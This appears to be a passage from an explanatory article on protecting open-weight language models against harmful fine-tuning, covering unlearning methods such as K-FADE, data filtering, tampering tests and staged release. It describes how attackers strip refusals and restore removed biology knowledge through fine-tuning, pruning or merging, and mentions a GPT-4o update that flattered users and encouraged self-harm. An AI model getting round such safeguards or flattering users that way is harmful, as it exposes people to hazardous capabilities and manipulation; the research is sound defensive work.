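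OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. In the experiment, the two did about equally well in biology once the researchers had removed the models' refusals. Halving a dataset probably leaves most of its facts in place, because important ones tend to appear in many documents. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document.

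Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that when new open models are judged against existing ones, each can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk keeps rising. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. Worst-case testing can give a developer reason not to publish a model, but it doesn't make the model safer. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and developers would then need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning. They cite TAR as an example of such research.

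### When the developer keeps the weights

Some companies fine-tune a model on data that a customer sends, and keep the resulting weights on their own servers. Harmful or carelessly chosen data can still undo unlearning, but the company can repair the damage before anyone uses the model.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested a cheap way to do this. Their unlearning method, K-FADE, changes the weights in this direction:

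$$\delta \propto (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_F$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_F$ points toward faster forgetting. The matrix *G* measures how strongly a change in each direction alters the model's outputs on the retain set, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. In effect, dividing by *G* shrinks the changes that would disturb other knowledge.

Suppose a model has two weights that contribute equally to forgetting, but changing the first disturbs the retain set 100 times as much as changing the second by the same amount. Raising both by 0.1 gives a forgetting gain of 0.2 and a disturbance of ½(100 × 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.505. K-FADE would raise the first by only 0.001 for every 0.1 it adds to the second. This gives about half the forgetting gain (0.101) and about a hundredth of the disturbance (0.005).

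K-FADE does not resist tampering. McKinney and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, and 200 steps of fine-tuning on related documents brought back nearly all of the model's WMDP biology score. But a company can save the change δ that unlearning made and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{served}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \delta$$

Adding saved numbers to the weights restored part of the unlearning, even in models fine-tuned directly on the forget set. It worked considerably better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM, and it takes almost no compute compared with unlearning again.

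The same calculation is useless for published weights, because an attacker fine-tunes the model after the developer's last change and would have to choose to add δ. A developer that hosts fine-tuning can add δ itself once training ends and check the result before making the model available.

### What developers report, and what researchers recommend

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025 and found a published tampering test for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The documentation for six models mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, sometimes in only a few sentences. None of the ten had documentation that mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may do work they don't report, but outsiders can't judge the results.

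Casper and colleagues recommend training against a wider range of simulated attacks than TAR and similar methods use, and running defences for longer or building them into pretraining. They also suggest studying models that never learned a subject, such as the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, to find out what unlearning should aim to produce. They leave open the possibility that no method applied after pretraining can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

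Casper and colleagues want common testing standards that cover more than fine-tuning. An attacker can also prune a model, merge it with another, store its weights at lower precision or change its activations, and researchers have rarely tested defences against these methods in combination. Testers also need to agree on how to measure an attacker's effort, since measuring it in steps, tokens, computing time or human work can give different results. Casper and colleagues warn that without shared tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

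Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages. A developer can first offer it to a small group or through its own servers, watch how people use it, and change the safeguards before publishing the weights. Staged release helps only until the weights are published. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in the same way. For models already in circulation, Casper and colleagues propose better methods of tracing which model a modified copy came from, so that researchers can at least follow how it spreads.

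### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the attack burdensome. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on which burden the defence places on the attacker.

Computing time is a weak barrier to attackers. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. Rosati and colleagues proved that an informed attacker can enlarge the model to undo defences that slow training itself.

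The need for data may be a stronger barrier. Attackers could restore the knowledge in most of the unlearned Llama 3 models with a few dozen passages of ordinary biology, because the hazardous facts were still in the weights. An attacker facing a filtered model has to supply those facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, based on what WMDP cost to make, that collecting suitable data could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work. A novice would find it very hard to assemble such data, and an expert who could do so would have less need of the model. This is the best argument for making attacks harder, though nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

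Sharing weakens the argument because only one attacker has to pay to remove a safeguard. If that costs $100 and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is 10 cents each. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already published thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Filtering could likewise stop offering protection once one capable group trained the missing knowledge into a model and published the weights, even if that training was expensive.

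A safeguard can also do harm if a developer relies on it to publish a model it would otherwise have kept private. This is a real danger because outside testers have found much less resistance than developers claimed. The danger is smallest when the decision to release does not depend on the safeguard. OpenAI judged gpt-oss by what it could do after its refusals were removed, so any difficulty an attacker has in removing them is an extra margin of safety. A developer that publishes a more dangerous model because its safeguard survived 500 steps of fine-tuning has no such margin, and can't take the weights back if further fine-tuning removes the safeguard.
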